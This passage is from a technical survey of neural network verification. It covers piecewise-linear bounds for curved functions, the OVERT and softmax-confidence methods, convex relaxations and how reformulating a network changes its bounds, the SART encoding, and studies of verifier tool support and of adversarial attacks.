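The function $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how an over-approximation works. Because it curves upwards, a chord (a straight line between two points on the curve) lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Splitting the interval at $\tfrac12$ gives two chords, $\tfrac12x$ and $\tfrac32x-\tfrac12$. The tangents at the middle of each half are $\tfrac12x-\tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac32x-\tfrac9{16}$.

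| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chords | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Tangents | −0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.9375 |

The chords are furthest from the curve at $0.25$ and $0.75$, and the tangents are furthest from it at $0$, $0.5$ and $1$. The largest gap is $\tfrac1{16}$ in both cases. With $n$ equal segments this gap is $1/(4n^2)$, so ten segments reduce it to $0.0025$.

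Each bound needs one ReLU, and in this example the two bounds are exactly $\tfrac1{16}$ apart everywhere. An extra input $e$ can therefore represent every value between them:

$$y=\tfrac12x+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr)-e,\qquad 0\le e\le\tfrac1{16}.$$

For every $x$, some allowed $e$ makes $y$ equal to $x^2$. The rewritten network can therefore reproduce the original's output on every input, so a property that holds for all inputs of the rewritten network also holds for the original. But $y$ can also take values that $x^2$ never takes.

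Suppose the property is that $x-x^2$ never exceeds $0.35$. The verifier can prove this, because the largest value of $x-y$ is $0.3125$, at $x=0.5$ and $e=\tfrac1{16}$. If the limit is $0.3$ instead, the same point is a counterexample to the rewritten query. Running the original function at that point gives only $0.5-0.5^2=0.25$, so the counterexample is spurious and the property remains undecided, even if the verifier is complete. With three segments, the largest value of $x-y$ falls to exactly $0.25$, so the verifier can prove the limit of $0.3$.

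For most functions, the distance between the lower bound $l(x)$ and the upper bound $u(x)$ varies. The extra input can then be a guess $w$ at the function's value, which the network clips to the allowed range:

$$y=l(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(w-l(x)\bigr)-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(w-u(x)\bigr).$$

If the box for $w$ covers all the values that the bounds allow, $y$ can take every value between them and no others.

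Piecewise linear bounds also work for functions with jumps, including a step in the middle of a network. For a function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between $-\eta$ and $0$ is an upper bound, and one that rises between $0$ and $\eta$ is a lower bound, where $\eta$ is a small positive width. The two differ only within $\eta$ of the jump. A smaller $\eta$ makes the bounds tighter but the ramps steeper, which requires larger weights.

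Euclidean length needs bounds in several variables. In the plane, take eight unit vectors $d_1,\dots,d_8$ at equal angles. Then

$$\max_i d_i\cdot v\;\le\;\lVert v\rVert_2\;\le\;\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/8)}\,\max_i d_i\cdot v ,$$

and the upper bound is about 8% above the lower one. For $v=(3,4)$, whose length is 5, the bounds are about $4.95$ and $5.36$. To prove that two aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart, it is enough to show that the lower bound never drops below 500.

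A ReLU network can be fitted to a curved function, as in the LSNC-ReLU drone benchmark, but a proof about the fitted network carries over to the original function only if the query also includes a bound on the fitting error.

### Equations of motion: OVERT

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, use piecewise-linear bounds to check control loops. At each time step, a neural network reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action, and the equations of motion give the next state. One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor should balance upright. With angle $\theta$, angular velocity $\omega$ and motor torque $u$, their constants give

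$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+0.1\,\omega_t,\qquad \omega_{t+1}=\omega_t+0.1\,(2\sin\theta_t+8u_t).$$

The controller is a ReLU network, so the sine is the only part that a ReLU verifier can't handle.

For longer formulas, OVERT first introduces a variable for each step. It breaks $\sin(x^2+y-\log z)$ into a square, an addition, a logarithm, a subtraction and a sine, and only the square, the logarithm and the sine need bounds. For a product, it shifts both factors to make them positive, then rewrites the product as $\exp(\log x+\log y)$. This introduces three curved functions, while the identity $4xy=(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2$ would need only two squares.

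OVERT then splits each function's input range wherever the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards, and bounds each part with chords on one side and tangents on the other. It places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. To protect against rounding errors, it moves both bounds slightly away from the curve.

Before this small shift, the bounds must also meet the curve at the ends of each part so that neighbouring parts join up. With only two tangents, this rule would raise the largest gap for $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ from $\tfrac1{16}$ to $\tfrac14$. Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments in their experiments to keep the relative error below 2%.

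OVERT writes the bounds as sums of small triangular functions built from maxima and minima. The formula with one ReLU per breakpoint gives the same bounds with about half as many ReLUs.

To check the pendulum over 25 time steps, OVERT chains 25 copies of the controller and the bounded equations. Each sine needs a range for its angle, so OVERT first computes a box of possible states for every step. These boxes grow quickly because they ignore the relation between angle and velocity. OVERT can use them only to construct the bounds, and then check whether any path through the whole chain reaches an unsafe state. It can also compute boxes of reachable states, and keep them small by computing some of them over several previous steps at once. Both methods search with a mixed-integer solver.

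Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV and dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. In one problem, a pendulum's angle had to stay above $-0.2167$ radians. In another, the first state variable of a cart with a rotating weight had to stay between $-2$ and $2$.

| System | OVERT, direct query | OVERT, reachable states | dReal | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 25 steps | Proved in 77 s | Proved in 99 s | No answer in 12 hours | Finished in 483 s, too loose to prove it |
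| Cart, 15 steps | Proved in 79 s | Proved in 232 s | Proved in 12,655 s | No answer in 12 hours |

The comparison with NNV is weak evidence. NNV was designed for continuous time, so Sidrane and colleagues added support for discrete steps themselves, and they suspect that numerical errors distorted some of NNV's results.

For the cart's largest controller, which had three layers of 100 ReLUs, the direct query took less than 9 minutes, while computing the reachable states took more than 18 hours. The solver's running time depended much more on the number of ReLUs in the controller than on the number of segments in the bounds, so tighter bounds added little time.

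An over-approximation can sometimes refute a property too. In one example, a car was supposed to reach a goal area within ten steps, but none of the boxes of reachable states touched that area. Since the boxes contain every real path, this proved that the car never arrives in time.

All these results apply to the equations with time steps, so they do not prove anything about a real pendulum, which moves continuously between the steps.

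### Softmax confidence in two runs

No useful classifier can give every pair of similar inputs the same label, so Athavale and colleagues require the labels to match only when the network's confidence in the first input is above a threshold $\kappa$. They check this requirement by self-composition. When the property is fairness, the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender.

With more than two classes, the confidence no longer depends on a single difference. Let $M$ be the largest score other than $z_i$. The remaining $n-1$ exponentials add up to at least $e^M$ and at most $(n-1)e^M$, so

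$$\mathrm{Sig}\bigl(z_i-M-\log(n-1)\bigr)\;\le\;\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i\;\le\;\mathrm{Sig}(z_i-M),$$

where $\mathrm{Sig}$ is the sigmoid. The paper prints the lower bound with $+\log(n-1)$, which would give $\tfrac23$ for three equal scores, although softmax returns $\tfrac13$. Its error calculation uses the correct sign.

Athavale and colleagues then approximate the sigmoid with 35 line segments, built from maxima and minima, with an error $\delta$ of at most $0.005$. They use the lower bound as the confidence. For the class with the highest score, it differs from the true confidence by at most

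$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}+2\delta .$$

| Number of classes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without the $2\delta$ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

To certify a network for confidences above $\kappa$, Athavale and colleagues run the query with $\kappa$ minus this error. Their soundness theorem also requires the approximated confidence to be above one half. They limit the method to between two and five classes because the error grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, the error would be too large for any threshold below 1 to meet the theorem's requirement.

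They tested four small networks, each with at most 50 neurons, trained on data about credit, income, law students and criminal defendants. The credit network was robust for confidences above $0.75$, and the other three for confidences above $0.5$. The fairness results were more mixed:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
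| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 min |

The network for COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants, has three classes, so its counterexamples can be spurious at the stated threshold. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on one counterexample for ethnicity, its confidence was $0.969$. The network is therefore unfair at confidences below $0.969$ and fair above $0.999$, but its fairness between those values is undecided. They subtract $0.171$ for three classes, but with $\delta=0.005$ their formula gives about $0.18$, so the proved threshold is slightly too low. A guarantee above $0.999$ may also cover few decisions, and a network that is never confident satisfies the property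 automatically.

A simpler encoding avoids the sigmoid and most of the error. If the confidence in class $i$ is above $\kappa$, then

$$z_i-z_j>\log\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\qquad\text{for every other class } j .$$

The query can use these linear inequalities in place of the confidence condition. They admit some inputs with a lower confidence, so the query is still an over-approximation, but the true confidence is always above

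$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)(1-\kappa)/\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa=0.99$ this is $0.980$ with three classes and $0.917$ with ten. Subtracting $0.171$ from $0.99$ gives only $0.819$.

### Verifiers that bound curved functions directly

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that current verifiers use linear bounds to handle general nonlinear functions. For $x^2$ on $[0,1]$, one chord and one tangent give $x-\tfrac14\le x^2\le x$, and each bound differs from $x^2$ by up to $\tfrac14$. If the verifier splits the range at $\tfrac12$, it gets the same four lines as the rewritten version with two segments. But the rewritten version has a fixed number of segments, while the verifier splits only when the bounds are too loose for the property and can keep splitting where necessary.

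A product has linear bounds too. When $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1,

$$\max(0,\;x+y-1)\;\le\;xy\;\le\;\min(x,y).$$

At $x=y=\tfrac12$, the bounds allow any value from $0$ to $\tfrac12$, although the product is $\tfrac14$. Splitting at $x=\tfrac12$ makes the bounds exact at that point.

GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits curved functions, uses bounds of this kind. For a product, it can mix the two lower bounds in any proportion, and do the same with the two upper bounds. It tunes these proportions to improve the final result. The tuning matters because the tightest bounds on one function do not always give the tightest bound on the whole network, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) points out. OVERT instead minimises the area between each curve and its bounds, regardless of the property being verified.

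*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* compares α,β-CROWN with and without this splitting. Most of the tests use classifiers of small colour images whose pixels may change by up to $1/255$. The experiments exclude queries that plain CROWN could prove and queries for which an attack found a counterexample. The time limit was 300 seconds per query.

| Network | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB | Queries not refuted |
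|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 44 | 82 | 100 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), 32 hidden neurons | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 49 | 67 |
| Power grid | 16 | 22 | 22 |

Splitting curved functions accounts for only some of these gains. The vision transformer and the power-grid network also contain ReLUs, and splitting only those proved 47 and 21 queries respectively. The sine network has no ReLUs, so it provides the clearest evidence that splitting curved functions helps. Choosing the right neuron to split mattered most there. An older rule for choosing neurons, with splits always in the middle of the range, proved 9 queries. A better rule raised this to 56, and better splitting points added another 4.

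In the power-grid benchmark, the specification is also not piecewise linear. The network outputs an operating plan for power plants that must satisfy physical constraints containing sines, products and squares. These constraints become extra nodes after the network, just as linear conditions become extra layers.

Splitting a curved function never makes it exactly affine, so it doesn't guarantee completeness the way splitting ReLUs does. With small enough pieces, a verifier can still prove a property that holds by a clear margin, but it may never prove one that holds with equality. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that verification is at least as hard with smooth activations as with ReLU, and that the exact complexity is still unsettled.

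Direct bounds are now also used on the kind of problem OVERT addresses. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound with linear bounds to nonlinear systems controlled by a neural network.

### Choosing between the two routes

Direct bounds are better when a network contains many curved neurons and the verifier has a rule for them. Rewriting the sine network with ten segments per bound would take at least 18 ReLUs for each of its 400 neurons, or 7,200 in total, not counting any needed to represent the values between the bounds. Sidrane and colleagues tried OVERT on a controller with 25 tanh neurons and got tight results, but they do not expect the method to scale as well with tanh controllers as with ReLU controllers.

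Piecewise-linear bounds make more sense when a few curved functions surround a ReLU network, as in the pendulum example. They also help when the verifier has no rule for a function, or when the user wants to check a result with a second tool that supports only ReLU. The user, rather than the tool developer, is then responsible for making sure the bounds are correct. A bound that crosses the curve even slightly can make a false property look proved. This is easy to prevent for a function of one variable, since chords and tangents are valid bounds wherever the curve bends in only one direction.

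## Do two ways of writing the same function give the same bounds?

Two formulas for the same function can give different bounds, because a verifier computes bounds from the individual operations in a formula. An exact rewrite can therefore make a function harder to verify.

### The maximum of two numbers

If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, $\max(x,y)$ is at most 1. A verifier with native support for the maximum finds this bound immediately. The maximum never falls when $x$ or $y$ rises, so it is largest when both are at their upper limits.

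The same function can also be written as $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. Interval arithmetic puts $x-y$ between $-1$ and $1$, the ReLU between 0 and 1, and the sum between 0 and 2.

The triangle relaxation does better:

$$y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\;\le\; y+\frac{x-y+1}{2}\;=\;\frac{x+y+1}{2}\;\le\;1.5 .$$

The bound is worst at $(1,1)$. There $x-y$ is zero, so the ReLU returns zero, but the triangle allows $\tfrac12$.

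Splitting on the sign of $x-y$ removes the error. The formula reduces to $x$ if $x\ge y$ and to $y$ if $x\le y$, and neither exceeds 1.

The loss is larger for a max-pooling window of four numbers between 0 and 1. In a tournament, each comparison adds its own error:

| Treatment | Upper bound, two numbers | Upper bound, four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Native maximum | 1 | 1 |
| ReLUs, interval arithmetic | 2 | 4 |
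| ReLUs, triangle relaxation | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| ReLUs, case splitting | 1, in 2 cases | 1, in 4 to 8 cases |

Suppose we want to prove that the maximum of two numbers stays below 1.2. An incomplete verifier that could prove this with a native maximum returns "unknown" when the maximum is rewritten with ReLU. A complete verifier still proves it, but has to work through two cases. It repeats this extra work many times in a network with thousands of pooling windows.

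### Can a better formula avoid the loss?

For functions of one variable, the right formula often gives exact bounds. Clipping $x$ to the interval from 0 to 1 is a simple example. The two ReLUs can sit side by side or one inside the other, and for $x$ between $-1$ and $2$ the bounds are quite different:

| Formula | Interval arithmetic | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $-1$ to $2$ | $-\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac43$ |
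| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ | $0$ to $1$ | $0$ to $1$ |

In the nested formula, the outer ReLU is never negative, so the result can't exceed 1. The inner ReLU is never negative either, so the outer one is at most 1 and the result is at least 0. Even interval arithmetic keeps the bounds between 0 and 1, but the formula needs a second hidden layer.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use nested ReLUs like these as building blocks. They ask which continuous piecewise-linear functions can be written as a ReLU network for which a given relaxation is exact, meaning that the computed lower and upper bounds equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box.

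| Relaxation | Functions of one variable with an exact network |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | All monotone functions, but not all convex ones |
| DeepPoly | All monotone and all convex functions; others not settled |
| Triangle | All monotone and all convex functions; others not settled |
| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | All functions, with one hidden layer |

Absolute value is a convex function that defeats interval arithmetic. Written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, it gets an upper bound of 2. Baader and colleagues cite earlier work by Mirman and co-authors, who showed that no other ReLU network solves the problem. The triangle relaxation gives the exact bound, because the two upper lines add up to

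$$\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}=1 .$$

Small changes to a formula can also change the bounds from tools that always use the same lower line for an unstable ReLU. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, a tool that uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge z$ bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from below by $-1$. If the same function is written as $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the tool gets the exact lower bound, $x-x=0$. A tool that tunes the slope of the lower line, as α-CROWN does, can reach 0 with either formula.

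Rewriting a function of two variables can't always make its bounds exact. Baader and colleagues prove that for every finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x,y)$, the triangle relaxation is inexact on some box. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that uses only a ReLU's input and output, so the result also applies to DeepPoly and interval arithmetic. It holds even though the maximum is a simple function, both monotone and convex.

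Their proof looks closely at the diagonal $x=y$. A finite network has finitely many ReLUs, so somewhere on the diagonal there is a small box in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside that box, some network of the form

$$b+w_1x+w_2y+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$$

computes the same function, with triangle bounds at least as tight as those of the original network. After shifting and rescaling the box to the unit square, the only such formula for the maximum is $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, whose upper bound is 1.5.

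The one- and two-variable cases differ because the triangle is exact when the ReLU's input is at either end of its range and loosest when the input is zero. With one variable, the ends of the box are also the ends of that range, but with two variables, the corner $(1,1)$ has $x-y=0$, which is in the middle of the range.

The theorem does not rule out exact bounds on a single box that the user has chosen in advance. On the unit square,

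$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-y-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\bigr)$$

equals the maximum, and interval arithmetic bounds it exactly between 0 and 1. But if both inputs lie between 0 and $\tfrac12$, the outer ReLU is always on and has no effect. The triangle relaxation then gives an upper bound of $0.75$ instead of $0.5$. The added ReLU worked on the unit square only because its constant was already the correct upper limit.

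### Relaxing several inputs together

The triangle relates the ReLU's output only to the difference $x-y$, so it can't tell $(1,1)$ from $(0,0)$. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax the ReLU together with the affine map in front of it, using the separate limits on each input. For $x-y$ on the unit square, their formula gives two new upper bounds:

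$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\le x,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\le 1-y .$$

Adding $y$ to both sides of the second inequality gives $\max(x,y)\le1$ without any splitting. This is consistent with the theorem of Baader and colleagues, which concerns relaxations that use only the combined input $x-y$.

A ReLU with many inputs can need exponentially many of these inequalities, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues add them only as needed. Their method finds the inequality that a given point in the current relaxation violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. They report that a fast bound-propagation program built this way verified more than a linear program with full triangles at every neuron. The new relaxation is the tightest possible for one ReLU if its inputs range freely over a box, but a box doesn't capture how inputs in deeper layers depend on each other.

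Other tools relax several ReLUs of one layer jointly. This doesn't help with $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, which has only one unstable ReLU. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that k-ReLU, which groups up to $k$ unstable neurons, still gives a bound of 1.5 for every $k$. They get the exact bound by including the input $y$ in the group, which gives the same two inequalities as above. The bound is also exact for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, as long as the network compares them one after another.

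### Limits of joint relaxations

Even a relaxation that treats a whole layer at once can be inexact. Mao and colleagues prove this with a construction whose simplest case has one input between $-1$ and $1$:

$$f(x)=|x|+\bigl|\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\bigr| .$$

The true minimum is $\tfrac12$. After the first layer, the pairs $(x, \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ form a bent line from $(-1,0)$ through $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The smallest convex region containing this line is a triangle, which also contains the point $(0,\tfrac12)$, where both absolute values are zero. A relaxation that passes only this region to the next layer therefore gives a lower bound of 0. Scaling the output can make the error arbitrarily large.

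Writing the function differently solves the problem. For every $x$ in the range,

$$f(x)=\tfrac12+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr),$$

and since neither ReLU can be negative, interval arithmetic immediately gives the exact lower bound of $\tfrac12$. For this function, a better formula helps more than a much more expensive relaxation.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the limit either. Mao and colleagues let the number of layers relaxed together grow with the network's depth, up to any fixed fraction of it below one. They then insert layers that only copy their input, until no jointly relaxed group reaches from the first part of the network to the last. This leaves the function unchanged but brings back the old error. The problem affects relaxations that span a limited number of layers. CROWN, which substitutes its bounds backwards through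 the whole network, loses no precision at a layer that only copies values.

Mao and colleagues also show that extra ReLUs can restore exactness. They compute the network's true minimum $m$ and maximum $n$ on one input set and append the clipping formula

$$m+\mathrm{ReLU}(f-m)-\mathrm{ReLU}(f-n).$$

A relaxation that covers both ReLUs together limits their difference to between 0 and $n-m$, so its final bounds are exact. The paper acknowledges that the method isn't practical, because anyone who knows $m$ and $n$ no longer needs a verifier.

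They present this as something that single-neuron relaxations can't do, but for one fixed input set that is not right. The nested form

$$n-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(n-m-\mathrm{ReLU}(f-m)\bigr)$$

gives the same exact bounds with interval arithmetic. Joint relaxations have a real advantage when one network has to be exact on every box, as in the theorem about the maximum.

Tighter relaxations can also reduce the number of case splits a verifier needs. For a maximum of $d$ numbers, computed by $d-1$ comparisons in a row, Mao and colleagues count $2^{d-1}$ cases with single-neuron relaxations (512 for ten numbers) and one case with their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. Their count assumes the least favourable order of splits. If the verifier splits on the last of the nine comparisons first, one of the two cases has only the tenth number as its output, so its bound is already exact. Splitting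 on the other comparisons from last to first gives ten cases in total, as many as a native maximum would need. The number of cases for a rewritten operation therefore also depends on how well the verifier chooses where to split.

### Relaxations with products of variables

Semidefinite relaxations keep a separate entry for each product of two variables, so they can use the equation $h(h-z)=0$. Together with $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$, this equation defines $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly. Semidefinite relaxations require much more computation than linear bounds.

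The way a neuron is written also affects the bounds. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) write each ReLU input as $z=p-q$, where $p$ and $q$ are at least zero and $pq=0$. Then $p$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $q$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, the same pair that carries a value through a layer. Every variable in this form is nonnegative, so the product of any two variables is too, and the relaxation can include that condition for every product. In a test on 100 ReLU networks, the bounds were tighter than those of the standard semidefinite relaxation and matched the exact value in 95% of instances. But the fast solver may stop at a local optimum. Its value is a valid bound only if a separate check confirms that the solution is globally optimal, and the check does not always succeed.

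*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) proves that a related relaxation is exact for some networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other unstable ReLU, and the shared inputs affect both through a single common number. Few trained networks will meet these conditions, because nearly every neuron in a fully connected layer uses every input.

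### Fewer binary variables with absolute values

Reformulation can also make an exact method faster. The usual mixed-integer encoding gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, avoid some of these variables by writing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\frac{z+|z|}{2}.$$

When a solver minimises an expression that contains $+|z|$, it can replace $|z|$ with a new variable $t$ and require $t\ge z$ and $t\ge-z$. Minimising lowers $t$ until it equals $|z|$, so the solver needs no binary variable. If the expression contains $-|z|$, minimising raises $t$ instead, and the solver needs a binary variable to keep $t$ equal to $|z|$. It also needs one when $|z|$ appears in an equation between two layers, because nothing there moves $t$ towards $|z|$.

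Each ReLU in the last hidden layer enters the output directly, with its own weight. For a lower bound on the output, the ReLUs with positive weights need no binary variables. For an upper bound, the solver minimises the negative of the output, so the ReLUs with negative weights need none. Across the two calculations, this halves the number of binary variables for the last hidden layer.

A single query usually needs a bound in only one direction, so the solver can drop anywhere from none to all of a layer's binary variables. In the two-neuron network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, both weights are positive. The solver therefore needs both binary variables to prove $y<2.5$, which requires an upper bound, but neither to prove $y>-0.5$, which requires a lower bound.

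The same saving is possible without the absolute value. For a ReLU with a positive weight, the solver could minimise over $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$, the lower two sides of the triangle, and $h$ would equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ at the minimum.

Xu and colleagues compared their encoding with the standard one on several fully connected networks, with 100 correctly classified images for each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per query. These are the results for a digit classifier with five layers of 50 neurons:

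| | Standard encoding | SART |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 68 | 70 |
| Counterexample found | 13 | 13 |
| Timed out | 19 | 17 |
| Mean time, timeouts included | 586.5 s | 537.1 s |
| Mean time, timeouts left out | 254.9 s | 199.7 s |

The largest reported reduction for any network is 34.4%, but that leaves out the queries that timed out. When those are counted as taking the full time limit, the reductions range from 1.8% to 23.5%. Leaving out timeouts means comparing averages over different sets of queries, here 81 and 83, while counting them at the limit understates how long they would have taken.

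The main restriction is that the number of binary variables does not fall in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues argue that no sound and complete method could use fewer binary variables unless P equals NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The assumption that P and NP differ seems too weak to support such an exact count. Halving the number of binary variables in every layer would still leave an exponential number of cases, which is consistent with that assumption.

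LayerABS, a verifier built to get more out of the encoding, treats each intermediate layer in turn as if it were the last. The tighter bounds from one layer make more neurons stable in the next. LayerABS reduced the share of timeouts by up to 40% and the running time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN. But it also uses bound propagation and encodes only the last few layers exactly at first, so these gains don't show the effect of the new encoding alone. The networks were also small; the largest digit classifier had nine layers of 200 neurons.

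Xu and colleagues also conclude that networks should be designed so that half the weights of unstable neurons are positive and half are negative. With 20 such weights, computing both bounds takes at most $2^{10}+2^{10}=2{,}048$ cases if they are evenly divided, but over a million if all have the same sign. They have not yet tested whether balanced networks are easier to verify in practice. If a query needs only one bound, 20 weights of the favourable sign would be better still, because they require no splitting in the last layer.

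### Choosing an encoding

A formula should compute each ReLU once and reuse the result, because the triangle relaxation treats two copies of a ReLU as unrelated, just as it does with two copies of a network. Suppose a network needs both the minimum and the maximum of $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1. With a shared $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, the minimum is $a-r$ and the maximum is $b+r$, so their sum is $a+b$, which is at most 2. With two separate ReLUs, the upper bound on the sum rises to 2.5. Sharing the ReLU also gives a complete verifier one neuron to split on instead of two.

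The limits on each ReLU's input should be as tight as possible, because the triangle grows with the range. In the tournament for four numbers, the triangle relaxation allows each first-round winner to be as large as 1.5. Adding the constraint that neither can exceed 1 would lower the final bound from 2.25 to 1.5. A user can build this limit into the network by replacing each winner $m$ with $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-m)$. This replacement is valid only on the chosen box, and the verifier may treat the new ReLUs as unstable, so a tool that accepts the limits directly is preferable. Shrinking the input box has a similar effect, if the specification allows it.

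Native support is preferable when the tool's bounds for the operation are good, but they aren't always. Take $\max(x,y)-x-y$ on the unit square, which is never above 0. A native rule that uses only $\max(x,y)\le1$ gives an upper bound of 1. The version with a ReLU gives the upper bound $(1-x-y)/2$, which is at most $\tfrac12$. A better native rule that also uses $\max(x,y)\le x+y$ gives the exact bound of 0.

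If neither version is clearly better, a user can run both, and a proof for either one is enough.

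## How useful and reliable are the answers on rewritten problems?

Rewriting has allowed many more verifiers to start work on a problem, but experiments on whether they finish and whether their answers are correct have been less encouraging.

### What the DNNV study counted

For their 2021 study, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from earlier work on the 13 verifiers that DNNV covers, which gave 247 pairs of a verifier and a benchmark. They excluded 24 pairs because the benchmark contains activation functions that the verifier can't handle even with DNNV's help. Of the other 223, verifiers supported 68 (30%) on their own and 166 (74%) with DNNV. DNNV raised the number of benchmarks supported by Planet from 5 to 16, and by nnenum from 1 to 13.

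"Support" means only that the verifier can run on the benchmark. A verifier and benchmark count as a supported pair even if every run would time out, and the study doesn't report how many properties the verifiers proved or refuted.

Much of the gain probably came from converting files. For example, the networks in one benchmark, versions of the self-driving network DAVE, existed only in Neurify's own format, and their properties existed only in Neurify's source code, so no other verifier had used the benchmark. The study does not separate the effect of such conversions from that of simplifying networks or rewriting properties. A repeat today would start from a higher baseline, since every entrant in the 2026 competition reads ONNX.

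### Searching for violations with adversarial attacks

In their study of DNNF, which rewrites properties for adversarial attacks, Shriver and colleagues compared five attacks and the random tester TensorFuzz with four verifiers: Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and DeepZono, a part of the ERAN toolkit. Each job had up to eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and one hour. They counted only violations, so verifiers' proofs did not count.

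| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by attacks and TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, a small and a large network | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Two digit classifiers | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Shriver and colleagues removed the ACAS Xu problems known to have no violation, leaving 37. Verifiers did best on these, and the attacks and TensorFuzz added only three violations. Across all benchmarks, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

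The verifiers did poorly in the DroNet row because none of them supported the network's residual blocks, so they could not run on it. The same problem arose on a fifth benchmark, which tests whether two classifiers of small colour images always agree. The attacks could run on the network that combines the two classifiers, but the verifiers could not handle its parallel paths.

DAVE gives a fairer comparison. On the small network, with 10,277 neurons, Neurify found violations of 33 of the 50 properties. The attacks found more and were almost ten times as fast. On the large network, with 82,669 neurons, Neurify ran out of memory, while the median time for the attacks and TensorFuzz rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds.

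Some of the violations may not matter much in practice, because the DroNet properties cover every possible 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image, and nearly all of these look like noise that no camera would record. Individual attacks can also be unreliable. DeepFool, one of the five attacks, found 44 violations on the small DAVE network but none on the large one, where other attacks still found many. Shriver and colleagues suspect that its default settings are the cause.

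### ACAS Xu in physical units

Alberti and colleagues tested how verifiers perform on a rewritten network when the original is easy to verify. They checked each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network twice, once with normalised numbers and once with physical units, for which CAISAR moved the normalisation into the network.

The table counts the answers for each tool. Marabou appears twice, as the plain solver and as its Python wrapper, maraboupy.

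| Tool | Normalised query | Normalisation inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proofs, 4 timeouts | 2 proofs, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proofs, 2 counterexamples | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| Marabou | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 failures |
| maraboupy | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 1 false counterexample, 2 timeouts | 4 false counterexamples, 6 timeouts |

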